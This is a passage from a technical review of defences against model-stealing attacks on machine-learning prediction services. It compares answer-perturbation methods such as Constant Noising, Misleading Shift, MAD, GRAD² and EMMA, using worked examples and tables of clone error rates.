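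This guarantee depends on rare inputs, so it is less impressive than it looks. With standard normal inputs and *k* = 10, the square of e₁ is x²⁰, which averages about 655 million over the whole distribution. The largest of 100 random queries is typically about 2.5, so the average over the queries is only around a million. The defender scales the alteration so that the loss of accuracy on the queries is *U*, which makes the loss over the whole distribution hundreds of times larger. Nearly all of that excess comes from inputs around 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one input in 100,000 is farther out than that. On ordinary inputs, the clone is about as accurate as the altered answers.

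Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to linear functions with many variables, some of which have no effect on the answer. The attacker uses LASSO or Elastic Net, two methods that fit a linear function and drop variables that seem not to matter. The defence, called Misleading Variable Projection, fits a linear function of the wrong set of variables to the true answers, then moves the true answers towards the fitted ones as far as *U* allows. The attacker then selects the wrong variables. The paper is inconsistent about how the defender picks the set. In the text, the defender chooses variables that do not matter, but in the listed algorithm it keeps a random share of those that do.

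### Tests on simulated functions

Wang and colleagues used the simulated service mentioned earlier, with the quadratic function (2x − 1)², to compare four defences with no defence. The four were independent noise, long-range noise, Constant Noising and Order Disguise. The attacker sent 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 queries, with inputs between 0 and 1 that were mostly small. The attacker then chose the degree of the clone's polynomial with the Akaike information criterion, a standard complexity penalty. The degree could not exceed the cube root of the number of queries, so it was at most 7 even with 500 queries. The researchers ran each combination 100 times and measured the clone's error on 1,000 new inputs.

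At a utility loss of 0.25, long-range noise protected the model better than independent noise but much worse than Constant Noising. Order Disguise did best and was the only defence that pushed the clone's error above the utility loss. The other two penalties tested gave very similar results.

However, a utility loss of 0.25 is extremely high for this function, because it means a typical error of 0.5 on answers that lie between 0 and 1. Always guessing 0.4 would give a mean squared error of about 0.10 on the test's input distribution, so an honest user who took the answers at face value would do better to ignore them. Wang and colleagues also varied the utility loss from 0.01 to 1, with 100 queries. The low end of that range, where the typical error is 0.1, is closer to what a customer might accept.

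Misleading Variable Projection gave similar results in all seven simulations that tested it. In the one described in detail, the function had 40 variables, of which 15 mattered, and the attacker sent 50 queries. The 15 variables formed three groups of five near-copies, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. Over 20 runs, Misleading Variable Projection left the attacker with a worse clone and a less accurate selection of variables than independent, long-range or constant noise did.

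In both simulations, the defender knew the attacker's method and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The results therefore show how much a defender can gain from good information about a naive attacker.

### Misleading Shift for classifiers

For classifiers, Wang and colleagues propose Misleading Shift, which shifts the predicted probabilities in every answer towards the same class. The defender finds the class the model predicts most often across the queries, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two classes, this is equivalent to applying Constant Noising to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of either class.

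Suppose a service scores comments for toxicity, most comments are normal, and δ = 1.5. The shift divides the odds that a comment is toxic by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33, which fall to 0.52, so the service returns about 0.34. A score of 0.90 becomes about 0.67. The top label changes from toxic to normal for every comment with an original score between 0.50 and 0.82.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the toxic-comment detector described earlier, which was trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attacker drew its queries either from the same dataset, which corresponds to a distribution-aware attacker, or from a separate collection of hateful and offensive posts. Their comparison covered no defence, shuffled probabilities, Reverse Sigmoid, Adaptive Misinformation and Misleading Shift.

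With no defence, 1,000 queries produced a clone with 85% accuracy, about 90% of the original's performance. That cost $10 at the assumed price of one cent per query. With the separate dataset, the attacker had to spend about $50. Having people label the original training data at the same price would have cost more than $1,000. Reverse Sigmoid, like shuffling, barely slowed the attacker. Adaptive Misinformation helped a little, but less when the attacker had the right kind of queries or many of them.

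Misleading Shift did far better than the others at every level of utility loss tested, and drove the clone's F1 score close to zero. The F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that are really toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. A score near zero means the clone labelled almost everything as normal. Wang and colleagues explain that the shift exaggerates the majority class in the attacker's training examples, so the clone overfits to it.

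The value of this to the owner depends on how well the defended service still detects toxic comments. A perfect copy of the shifted answers would have the same F1 score as the shifted service, so a low score for the clone is evidence of protection only if the service's own score stays higher. A small average utility loss can hide a large drop in detection. For example, if 90 of 100 comments have a toxicity score of 0.02 and the other 10 have a score of 0.80, setting δ = 1.5 lowers those scores to about 0.005 and 0.47. The average L1 distance is only about 0.09, yet the service now labels all ten toxic comments as normal. Honest customers pay for the detector to find those ten, so the added error on the rarer class matters more to them than the average over all queries.

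### What the defender has to know in advance

The defences of Wang and colleagues differ in how much information the defender needs about the attacker's training method and queries:

| Defence | Does the defender need to know the learning algorithm? | Does it need all the queries before answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Noising | No | No |
| Long-range noise, in order of arrival | No | No |
| Long-range noise, in order of input value | No | Yes |
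| Order Disguise | Yes, polynomial fitting | Yes |
| Misleading Variable Projection | Yes, linear fitting that selects variables | Yes |
| Misleading Shift | No, but the attacker must train on the altered probabilities | Only to find the commonest class |

A defender who guesses the attacker's learning algorithm wrongly can lose most of the benefit. In the five-query example of Order Disguise, an attacker who fitted a straight line would be off by only 0.08 at every input, less than half the typical error in the answers. Wang and colleagues' tailored defences against kernel regression and neural networks also depend on knowing which method the attacker uses.

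Some of the defences can work without a batch. A defender who knows that most comments are normal can fix the direction of Misleading Shift in advance and answer each query as it comes. Order Disguise is harder to adapt. If the defender fixed a misleading polynomial in advance and added its value to every answer, the clone would still learn it. But if honest users' inputs came from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the clone, their average squared error would equal the clone's, as under Constant Noising. The clone's error can exceed the utility loss only because the defender rescales the polynomial for each batch.

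Wang and colleagues leave to future work the case in which attacker and defender respond to each other query by query. Many commercial services answer queries as they arrive, so an attacker can study the early answers before choosing later queries, and the defender cannot take back answers it has already returned.

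## Steering the clone's training in one shared direction

For a neural network, the equivalent of Constant Noising is to make every altered answer push the clone's parameters in the same direction. This approach developed from an earlier defence that disturbed each training step separately.

### Prediction poisoning

The defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), called Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD), relies on the fact that a thief trains on answers that an honest customer only reads. It alters each posterior to push the clone's training step in the wrong direction.

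The clone's step on a clean answer *y* is, as before, Σᵢ yᵢ ∇ log f(x)ᵢ. If *G* is the table with the gradients ∇ log f(x)ᵢ as its rows, the step is Gᵀy. MAD looks for an altered posterior ỹ whose step, Gᵀỹ, makes the widest possible angle with Gᵀy, while the L1 distance between ỹ and *y* stays within a budget ε. For each query, it does the following:

1. Compute the true posterior *y*, and compute *G* on a surrogate network, because the defender cannot see the clone.
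2. For each class, work out the step that would follow from an answer giving that class a probability of 1. Pick the class whose step makes the widest angle with the clean one.
3. Mix the true posterior with that extreme answer, moving as far towards it as the budget allows.

This search is a shortcut and may miss the best alteration. Orekondy and colleagues chose it because standard gradient-based search often got stuck on poor solutions. A variant of MAD allows only answers that keep the top label.

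They also measured how far MAD turns the clone's training steps. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where the defender knew the clone's exact parameters, the average angle was 15.9° with a budget of 0.5, 24.9° with a budget of 1.0, and 114.7° with the maximum budget of 2. When the defender had to rely on a surrogate, the angle at the maximum budget fell to 76.5°. A step turned by 15.9° still goes 96% as far in its original direction, so the clone keeps learning. The step also moves sideways by about 27% of its length, and the damage depends on whether these sideways movements add up over thousands of queries.

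In MAD, Orekondy and colleagues deliberately alter each prediction independently, so that a thief gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. MAD does nothing to make the effects of these changes on the clone's training add up.

### How separate pushes can cancel

Mazeika and colleagues warn that the pushes from separately altered answers may cancel out. An idealised calculation illustrates how much protection a defender could lose if they do, though real training is more complicated.

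Suppose the attacker trains the clone on *N* answers. Let gᵢ be the training step that the clean answer to query *i* would cause, and hᵢ the change the defender's alteration makes to that step. One pass over the data moves the clone by about Σ(gᵢ + hᵢ), and training settles where this sum is zero. Without a defence, it settles at the clean solution, where Σgᵢ = 0.

If every alteration opposes its own clean step by the same proportion, say hᵢ = −0.3gᵢ, the sum Σ(gᵢ + hᵢ) becomes 0.7Σgᵢ, which is zero exactly where Σgᵢ is zero. The clone therefore still reaches the clean solution, even though the defender opposed every step. The attacker only needs about 1.4 times as many steps, or a learning rate about 1.4 times as high.

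Real alterations don't shrink in proportion to the clean steps, so suppose instead that each push has a fixed length *h*. If the directions are random and independent, the total push after *N* queries is about √*N* × *h*. If all the pushes point the same way, it is *N* × *h*. For 10,000 queries, that is about 100*h* compared with 10,000*h*.

The clone does not drift forever, because the clean part of the answers pulls it back. Suppose that, when the clone is a distance *D* from the clean solution, each example pulls it back with an average strength of λ*D*. Training settles where the total pull, Nλ*D*, equals the total push, which gives

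- *D* = h/λ for pushes in one direction, and
- *D* = h/(λ√N) for pushes in random directions.

Pushing the clone's training in random directions acts like independent noise, so the clone gets closer to the clean solution as the attacker collects more answers. More answers do not help the attacker against a shared direction, because it acts like a constant offset.

The pushes do not have to line up perfectly. If only 5% of each push's length *h* is in the shared direction and the rest is random, 10,000 queries produce a total push of 500*h* in the shared direction and about 100*h* in random ones. This tolerance matters because the defender controls only the few probabilities in each answer, while the clone may have millions of parameters. A single answer cannot push the clone exactly where the defender wants, but it can usually push it slightly in that direction.

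The calculation treats separate alterations as either exact opposites of the clean steps or completely random, but MAD's alterations are neither. They may share some direction by accident, for example if the same wrong class is often the most disruptive. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much they cancel in practice.

### Gradient redirection

Turning a step away from its clean direction leaves open where it should go, and the answer can differ for every query. Gradient redirection, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, lets the defender name a direction to push towards. (A version of it is among the defences that Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, tested on graph networks.)

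The defender chooses a target *z*, a list with one number for each of the clone's parameters. For each query, the task is then to

maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩, subject to Σᵢ ỹᵢ = 1, every ỹᵢ ≥ 0, and ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. This product measures how far the step goes in direction *z*. The first two constraints make ỹ a valid list of probabilities, and the third keeps its L1 distance from the true posterior within the budget.

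The inner product can also be written as Σᵢ ỹᵢcᵢ, where *c* = *Gz* contains one number per class. The value cᵢ measures how strongly probability on class *i* in the answer pushes the clone along *z*. Once the defender has these values, it no longer needs the parameters and only has to move probability from classes with low values to the class with the highest value.

Because the objective and the constraints are all linear, this is a linear programme, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist. But for a model with tens of thousands of classes, such a solver could need more than 10 gigabytes just to store the constraints for one answer. Mazeika and colleagues use a much simpler method, similar to filling a knapsack with the most valuable goods first:

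1. Sort the classes by value.
2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the most valuable class, or as much as it takes to reach 1.
3. Take the same amount from the least valuable class. If that class runs out, take the rest from the next least valuable, and so on.

The amount moved is ε/2 because L1 distance counts it twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

Suppose a classifier with four classes returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02), the values are (−0.3, 0.5, 2, −1), and the budget is 0.2. The defender can move 0.10 of probability. Class 3 has the highest value and goes from 0.08 to 0.18. Class 4 has the lowest value but only 0.02 to take, so the other 0.08 comes from class 1.

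| Class | True probability | Value | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.3 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −1 | 0 |

The push along *z*, Σᵢ ỹᵢcᵢ, rises from 0.03 to 0.274. The top label stays the same. It cannot change when the top class leads by more than ε, because that class can lose at most ε/2 and a rival can gain at most ε/2.

No other answer within the budget pushes further. If an answer added probability to any class other than the most valuable, the defender could move that addition to the most valuable class and increase the push without increasing the L1 distance. Similarly, taking probability from a class while a less valuable one still has some left wastes part of the budget. Mazeika and colleagues use this reasoning to prove by induction that the method always finds the best answer. The slowest step is sorting the *n*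 classes, so the running time grows in proportion to *n* log *n*.

MAD's mixing step would use the same budget less efficiently. Mixing the posterior in the example with an answer that gives class 3 a probability of 1 produces about (0.624, 0.178, 0.180, 0.018). This takes probability from every other class in proportion to how much it has, including class 2, which has a positive value. The push rises by 0.214 instead of the possible 0.244, a loss of about 12%. When Mazeika and colleagues set *z* to point directly against each clean step, gradient redirection also beat MAD at turning the steps, even when they measured the result by angle, as MAD does.

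### Computing the values, and how long it takes

The sorting method needs the values *c* = *Gz*, and building the whole table *G* takes a lot of computation. A network computes its output in a forward pass. A backward pass then works back through the same calculations to find the gradient of one number, such as the loss. *G* contains a separate gradient for each of *n* classes, so MAD needs *n* backward passes for every query.

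Mazeika and colleagues avoid this with double backpropagation, which finds the *n* values without ever computing *G*:

1. Run one ordinary backward pass on the surrogate, with ỹ as the training answer. This gives the step Gᵀỹ, with the contributions of all the classes already added together.
2. Take the inner product of that step with *z*. The result is a single number, Σᵢ ỹᵢcᵢ.
3. Run a second backward pass, through the calculations of the first, to find how this number changes with each ỹᵢ. Those slopes are the values cᵢ.

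The extra work roughly equals three more forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 possible next words, MAD would need 50,000 backward passes for each word.

With only 10 to 200 classes, the advantage is less certain. Mazeika and colleagues timed MAD and their full defence, GRAD², on the same graphics processor. Orekondy and colleagues had earlier reported much shorter times for MAD on a different one. In seconds per query, the results were:

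| Task | Classes | GRAD² | MAD, timed by Mazeika and colleagues | MAD, timed by Orekondy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.069 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 0.42 | 2.66 | 0.447 |

In the direct comparison, GRAD² is about four to six times as fast as MAD. At those speeds, altering the answers to the distribution-aware attacker's 183,763 CIFAR-10 queries would take about two hours with GRAD² and nearly eight with MAD.

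But MAD's original running times are 6 to 18 times shorter than those in the comparison, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they are also shorter than GRAD²'s. The two teams used different networks and hardware, so the absolute times are hard to compare. GRAD²'s time also rises sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, although both use images of the same size and the same type of network. Double backpropagation should take about as long on both, so some other part of the program presumably slows down as classes are added.

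Each defence noticeably slows the service. Orekondy and colleagues measured about 0.002 seconds for an undefended CIFAR-10 answer, and even their fast version of MAD took more than four times as long.

### The all-ones target

Gradient redirection alone does not coordinate the pushes across queries. If *z* points against the clean step for each query, the target changes from query to query and the pushes can cancel, as with MAD. To prevent this, Mazeika and colleagues use the same simple *z* for every query, a list in which every entry is 1.

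With this target, each altered answer pushes all the clone's parameters towards larger values. The value cᵢ is then the rate at which the surrogate's log-probability for class *i* rises when every parameter increases by the same small amount. A clone that drifts in this direction moves away from a good solution because the direction has very little to do with classifying images, not because it is especially harmful.

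Because the target is fixed in advance, two servers that never communicate would push the clone in the same direction, and so would answers sent to different accounts. As far as the target is concerned, the defence therefore keeps the advantage that Orekondy and colleagues wanted from altering each answer independently.

A constant target also makes it easy to process many queries together. The inner product for a batch is the sum of the inner products for its queries, and changing one answer affects only that query's term. One round of double backpropagation therefore gives the right values for every query in the batch.

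Reordering the all-ones list doesn't change it. Two networks of the same design can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and a defender can't know the order in the clone, so a random list would match its numbers with different units in each network. The all-ones list also works for a network of any size. Both properties may make it easier for a push designed on the surrogate to work on the clone.

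Evidence is mixed on whether the shared target itself improves protection. Mazeika and colleagues found that it did substantially better than a target opposing each clean step. But *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, and the shared all-ones target produced the less accurate clone in only 5 of 18 cases.

A defender can also choose a target that teaches the clone something specific. Mazeika and colleagues picked an image and a label at random and set *z* to the direction that would most quickly make the clone give the image that label. The image came from the defender's test set, so the attacker had never sent it as a query. After training, the clone gave the chosen label an abnormally high probability on that image, compared with other images and labels. An owner could use this hidden response as a watermark to help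 identify copies of the model.

The watermark test shows that small pushes can add up to a particular behaviour, but the researchers read the clone's parameters and updated the target after every training step. A real defender cannot see the parameters and has usually sent all the answers before the attacker starts training.

### The surrogate network

Both MAD and gradient redirection choose alterations that would disturb the surrogate and are meant to disturb the clone too. An alteration stays fixed once the attacker has the answer, but the clone's gradients change throughout training. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained the clone for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the collected answers, so each alteration had to work on 50 different versions of the clone.

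To check whether the defence transfers from the surrogate to the clone, they measured the cosine of the angle between the clone's training step and the target *z*. For each query, they subtracted the cosine with the true answer from the cosine with the altered one. A positive average means that the alterations push the clone towards *z*, so the defence transfers. They calculated this average after each training epoch, over three separately trained clones.

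They compared surrogates that differed in training data and training time. Some learned from the attacker's queries and others from the defender's own training data. In both cases, they copied the defender's model in the same way as the attacker would, and the researchers stopped them after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs. The main results were:

- Surrogates trained on the attacker's queries transferred better than those trained on the defender's data, and gave stronger protection.
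- Untrained surrogates, with random parameters, transferred very poorly.
- Surrogates with little training transferred better to the clone early in its training, and surrogates with more training transferred better later on.
- Stopping after 10 epochs gave the strongest protection in most cases, while 20, 30 and 40 epochs gave similar results to one another.

The last two results suggest that disturbing the clone early matters more than disturbing it late. GRAD² therefore uses the all-ones target and a surrogate trained for 10 epochs on the attacker's queries.

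Orekondy and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about training the surrogate. They tried surrogates with test accuracies of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that an untrained one protected the model best. They guessed that a surrogate with a high loss gives a more useful gradient. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may instead come from training the surrogates on the defender's data, which would fit their own tests. The two defences also have different aims, so a surrogate that works well for turning a step away from its clean direction may not be the best for pushing it towards a fixed target.

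The surrogate does not have to share the clone's architecture. Mazeika and colleagues kept the same alterations but had the attacker train a VGG-16, which has a quite different design. GRAD² remained about as effective. Orekondy and colleagues likewise found that MAD worked against clones of other designs.

Besides using a shared target, the defence uses information across queries in a less obvious way, by training the surrogate on the attacker's queries. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the attacker sends all its queries in one batch before training its clone. The defender can then train the surrogate on the full batch before returning any answers, so the alteration to the first answer can depend on the last query. The defender does not need to store a record of previous alterations, but the surrogate's parameters carry information from every query. The full defence therefore has much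 the same advantage as Order Disguise, which also needs to see all the queries first.

GRAD² has a shared target, a better method of choosing alterations, and a surrogate trained on the attacker's own inputs. Any of the three could make the clone worse, so comparing GRAD² with MAD does not isolate the effect of coordination.

### What a live service would have to change

In the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the defender has a set of queries that all come from one attacker. A live service does not know which customers are trying to steal its model, so it would have to decide what to train the surrogate on.

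The simplest choice is to train one surrogate on all recent traffic. If an attacker sends 30,000 of a month's 3 million queries, only 1% of the surrogate's training examples come from the attacker. The rest come from honest customers, whose inputs probably look much like the defender's own training data, so the surrogate would resemble the kind that transferred less well in the tests. This should be less of a problem against a distribution-aware attacker, whose queries look like honest ones, than against a knowledge-limited attacker.

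The owner could also train a separate surrogate for each account. An attacker with one account would face something close to the tested defence, at least after sending enough queries. But the owner would have to train and store a network for every customer, and an attacker could divide its queries among many accounts so that each surrogate is trained on only a fraction of them. The all-ones target would still be the same across those accounts, but the surrogates would be less well trained.

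The service would also have to answer the first queries before it had learned anything from them. It could start with a surrogate trained on its own data or on public images and update it as queries arrive, but its alterations to the early answers would be the least effective. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that online use would require such continual learning, but they did not test it. Stopping after 10 epochs also has no exact equivalent online, because an epoch is one pass through a fixed set of queries and a live stream has no fixed end. The owner would have to choose a window of recent queries and work out how long to train on it.

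Each update to the surrogate could slightly change the posterior that honest customers receive for the same input, which would be a nuisance for those who need reproducible results. The service could store each answer and reuse it, but it would then need a record of past inputs as well as the traffic it keeps for training.

An owner could avoid all of this by training a surrogate once, before launch, and never updating it. Each answer would then depend only on the current input and a fixed rule, so the defence would work on a live stream, give consistent answers and need no memory. Protection would probably be weaker, because the surrogate would never be trained on the attacker's queries. The service would still have to alter every answer, including those to honest customers, because gradient redirection cannot distinguish them from attackers.

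## What the shared-direction defence costs and how much it protects

The most direct test of whether a shared target helps is to run gradient redirection twice and change only the target. Mazeika and colleagues did this in the test mentioned earlier and found the all-ones target substantially better than one opposing each clean step. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth released their code as *model stealing defenses* (2022), with about 60 gigabytes of stored results from which other researchers can regenerate the graph of this comparison.

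However, the two targets differ in more than coordination. The all-ones direction has little to do with the task, whereas the opposing direction is meant to undo whatever the clone has just learned. A cleaner control would draw a new list of +1s and −1s at random for each query. These lists would have as little to do with the task as the all-ones list, but the pushes would share no direction.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three tasks and two types of attacker. As mentioned earlier, the all-ones target did worse in 13 of their 18 cases. Whether it did better or worse depended on how much accuracy the victim gave up. The table gives the clone's average error over the six combinations of task and attacker, so a higher number means a better defence:

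| Accuracy the victim gave up | Clone's error, all-ones target | Clone's error, opposing target | Cases won by all-ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41.6% | 40.9% | 4 of 6 |
| 2 points | 43.8% | 44.3% | 1 of 6 |
| 5 points | 46.3% | 47.9% | 0 of 6 |

Most of these differences are small. Even with no defence, the clones' accuracies in this study had a margin of 0.2 to 1.1 points, so a single win is weak evidence. But at five points the opposing target won every time. One possible reason is that its alterations are more coordinated than they look. If the most disruptive wrong class for pictures of cats is nearly always "truck", the clone is trained on the same error about cats thousands of times, and that error does not average out.

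One test supports the shared target and one counts mildly against it, so it is unclear how much the all-ones list adds to the defence.

### GRAD² against other defences

There is much more evidence on the full defence, GRAD², but, as explained earlier, its lead over MAD does not isolate the value of coordination.

For the two CIFAR tasks, Mazeika and colleagues trained Wide ResNet victims and clones from scratch. For the bird task, they started from ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. Each defence altered the answers to the attacker's queries at several strengths. The researchers compared clones when the defences had degraded the victim's answers by the same amount, measured either as 1, 2 or 5 points of added error or as an average L1 distance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

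The table shows the clone's error when the victim's own error rose by one or five points. "Aware" and "limited" stand for the distribution-aware and knowledge-limited attackers. "Random" is the random-noise baseline.

| Task and attacker | No defence | Added victim error | Random | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aware | 9.0% | 1 point | 9.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
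| | | 5 points | 10.6% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 10.2% | 1 point | 12.2% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| | | 5 points | 14.0% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100, aware | 35.5% | 1 point | 38.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| | | 5 points | 39.8% | 46.6% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, limited | 44.5% | 1 point | 50.9% | 47.6% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| | | 5 points | 54.5% | 60.2% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
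| CUB200, aware | 40.3% | 1 point | 48.5% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| | | 5 points | 56.0% | 66.8% | 56.0% | 60.7% |
| CUB200, limited | 41.3% | 1 point | 53.8% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| | | 5 points | 65.1% | – | 62.1% | 65.2% |

The dash marks a case where Adaptive Misinformation exceeded the L1 distance limit of 1.0 set by Mazeika and colleagues. Reverse Sigmoid exceeded it at every level of added error, so it is not in the table.

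GRAD² does best on CIFAR-10 against the distribution-aware attacker. Raising the victim's error from 6% to 7% raises the clone's error from 9.0% to 16.4%, an increase of 7.4 points, compared with 3.6 for MAD. The victim's lead over the clone grows from 3.0 to 9.4 points, but the clone is still right about 84% of the time.

Stronger alterations sometimes reduce the victim's accuracy more than the clone's. On the same task, adding two points to the victim's error raises the clone's error to 21.5%, and adding five raises it to 23.4%. Going from two to five lowers the victim's accuracy by three points and the clone's by only 1.9. On CIFAR-100 and the birds, however, the victim's lead over the distribution-aware clone keeps growing as the added error rises to five points.

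GRAD² produces the worst clone in 23 of the 36 cases across both kinds of budget. In five of those 23, it beats the next best defence by 0.3 points or less, which may be chance. Under MAD at an L1 distance of 0.1 or 0.2, the distribution-aware CIFAR-10 clone had an error of 8.7%, slightly lower than with no defence.

Compared against MAD alone, GRAD² does better in 33 of the 36 cases. The largest exception is the knowledge-limited attack on CIFAR-10 at five added points, where MAD leads by 3.5 points. The other two are knowledge-limited attacks on the bird model, at L1 distances of 0.1 and 0.2.

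Adaptive Misinformation is the strongest rival and wins 10 cases, six of them on birds. At two added points, the knowledge-limited bird clone has an error of 70.6% under Adaptive Misinformation and 60.7% under GRAD². Adaptive Misinformation also does well against the distribution-aware bird attacker, which is surprising because the method relies on queries being unfamiliar. Perhaps many of the ImageNet birds belong to species outside the victim's 200, so the victim's confidence on them was low. Adaptive Misinformation also wins all three L1 comparisons for the knowledge-limited attack on CIFAR-100, with a clone error of 61.2% against 56.8% at a distance of 0.5. Its real advantage may be larger, because L1 distance probably overstates how much the method harms honest users.

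In all these comparisons, the surrogate and the CIFAR clones had the same design, but GRAD² also remained effective in the VGG-16 test described earlier.

### When random noise does nearly as well

The random baseline is a useful comparison because nothing coordinates its alterations. How far it falls behind GRAD² varies greatly between tasks. The next table shows how much each defence adds to the distribution-aware clone's error when the victim accepts five points of its own:

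| Task | Query images per class | Added by random noise | Added by GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18,400 | 1.6 points | 14.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,600 | 4.3 points | 17.5 points |
| CUB200 | 150 | 15.7 points | 20.4 points |

We would expect this if independent noise averages out. An attacker can average away almost all of it with 18,400 images per class, but not with 150. GRAD² does similar damage in all three cases. Three data points can't prove this explanation, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in whether the networks had prior training. But the knowledge-limited attacks show the same order, and on the birds the clone's error is almost the same with random noise (65.1%) as with GRAD² (65.2%).

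If this pattern is general, GRAD² is most useful against attackers who can send many queries per class. When a model has hundreds of classes and its owner limits each customer to a few thousand queries, random noise might provide most of the same protection, with no surrogate and almost no computation.

### The price for users who need probabilities

One added point of error sounds cheap, but the L1 results show what happens to the rest of the answer. The table gives the clone's error under GRAD² at each L1 distance, with the result for one added point of victim error in the last column:

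| Task and attacker | No defence | L1 of 0.1 | L1 of 0.2 | L1 of 0.5 | One added point of victim error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aware | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 10.2% | 10.6% | 11.7% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, aware | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-100, limited | 44.5% | 46.3% | 48.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| CUB200, aware | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% | 54.1% |
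| CUB200, limited | 41.3% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 58.3% | 57.9% |

An L1 distance of 0.1 means the defender moves 5% of the probability in an average answer. At that distance, GRAD² adds only 0.4 to 1.8 points to the clone's error. It gives substantial protection only at a distance of 0.5, where the defender moves 25% of the probability.

The last two columns are within two points of each other in every row, so one added point of victim error corresponds to an average L1 distance of roughly 0.5. The distance must be somewhat larger for the distribution-aware attack on CIFAR-10, because the clone's error is higher at one added point of victim error than at a distance of 0.5. The victim's predicted label usually stays the same because the victim is usually confident.

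Mazeika and colleagues measured these distances on the attacker's queries, but honest users should expect changes of a similar size because gradient redirection uses its whole budget on every answer, unless the most valuable class reaches a probability of 1 first.

Suppose a customer uses the CIFAR-10 service to sort photographs and has a person check every answer with a confidence below 0.9. The owner allows an L1 distance of 0.5 per answer. If the true confidence in the top class is 0.98 and another class is the most valuable on the surrogate, the confidence falls to about 0.74. If the top class is itself the most valuable, the confidence rises to 1. If all ten classes were equally likely to be the most valuable, the checker would receive nine in ten of these answers, even though nearly all their labels are still right. The customer could lower the threshold to 0.7, but would then accept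 some answers that should have been checked.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the defence. Mazeika and colleagues present GRAD² as an alternative to truncation that lets companies return full probabilities without making their models easy to steal. A customer who only reads the top label loses little under GRAD², but would also lose little if the service returned labels alone. Truncation hurts the customers who need accurate probabilities, and GRAD² protects the model well only when it makes those probabilities unreliable.

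### A fixed mixing matrix

Wu and colleagues tested GRAD² as a rival to their own defence, EMMA. It multiplies every posterior by the same table of numbers, called a noise transition matrix. Each row of the matrix belongs to one class and determines how the defender redistributes that class's probability. Suppose the matrix for three classes is

| Original class | Share to class 1 | Share to class 2 | Share to class 3 |
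|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The posterior (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) then becomes (0.41, 0.39, 0.20). Class 1 still ranks first, but by only 0.02, and the L1 distance between the two posteriors is 0.58. Once the defender has the matrix, each answer takes only one small multiplication, whereas GRAD² has to run a surrogate network.

The defender learns the matrix before returning any answers, by simulating the theft on a surrogate:

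1. Take a batch of queries and alter the victim's answers with the current matrix.
2. Work out where one training step on those answers would take the surrogate.
3. Adjust the matrix so that the surrogate, after that step, gives less probability to the victim's top label. At the same time, keep that label's probability high in the altered answers. A weight sets the balance between the two aims.
4. Train the surrogate for one real step with the new matrix, and repeat until the matrix stops changing.

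EMMA is also a coordinated defence. The defender designs one fixed distortion for its effect on a model trained on many answers, and every answer about the same class has the same kind of error. The distortion is specific to the task, unlike the all-ones target.

With one point of victim accuracy given up, the clone's errors were:

| Task and attacker | No defence | Random | MAD | GRAD² | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
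| CIFAR-10, aware | 8.2% | 11.0% | 11.3% | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 14.8% | 15.8% | 19.4% | 22.6% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100, aware | 33.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, limited | 48.1% | 56.8% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 72.0% |
| CUB200, aware | 37.9% | 53.4% | 49.0% | 49.7% | 63.7% |
| CUB200, limited | 51.1% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 80.9% |

EMMA led to the worst clone in 17 of the 18 cases across the three accuracy budgets. The exception was the distribution-aware attack on CIFAR-10 with the five-point budget, where Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better.

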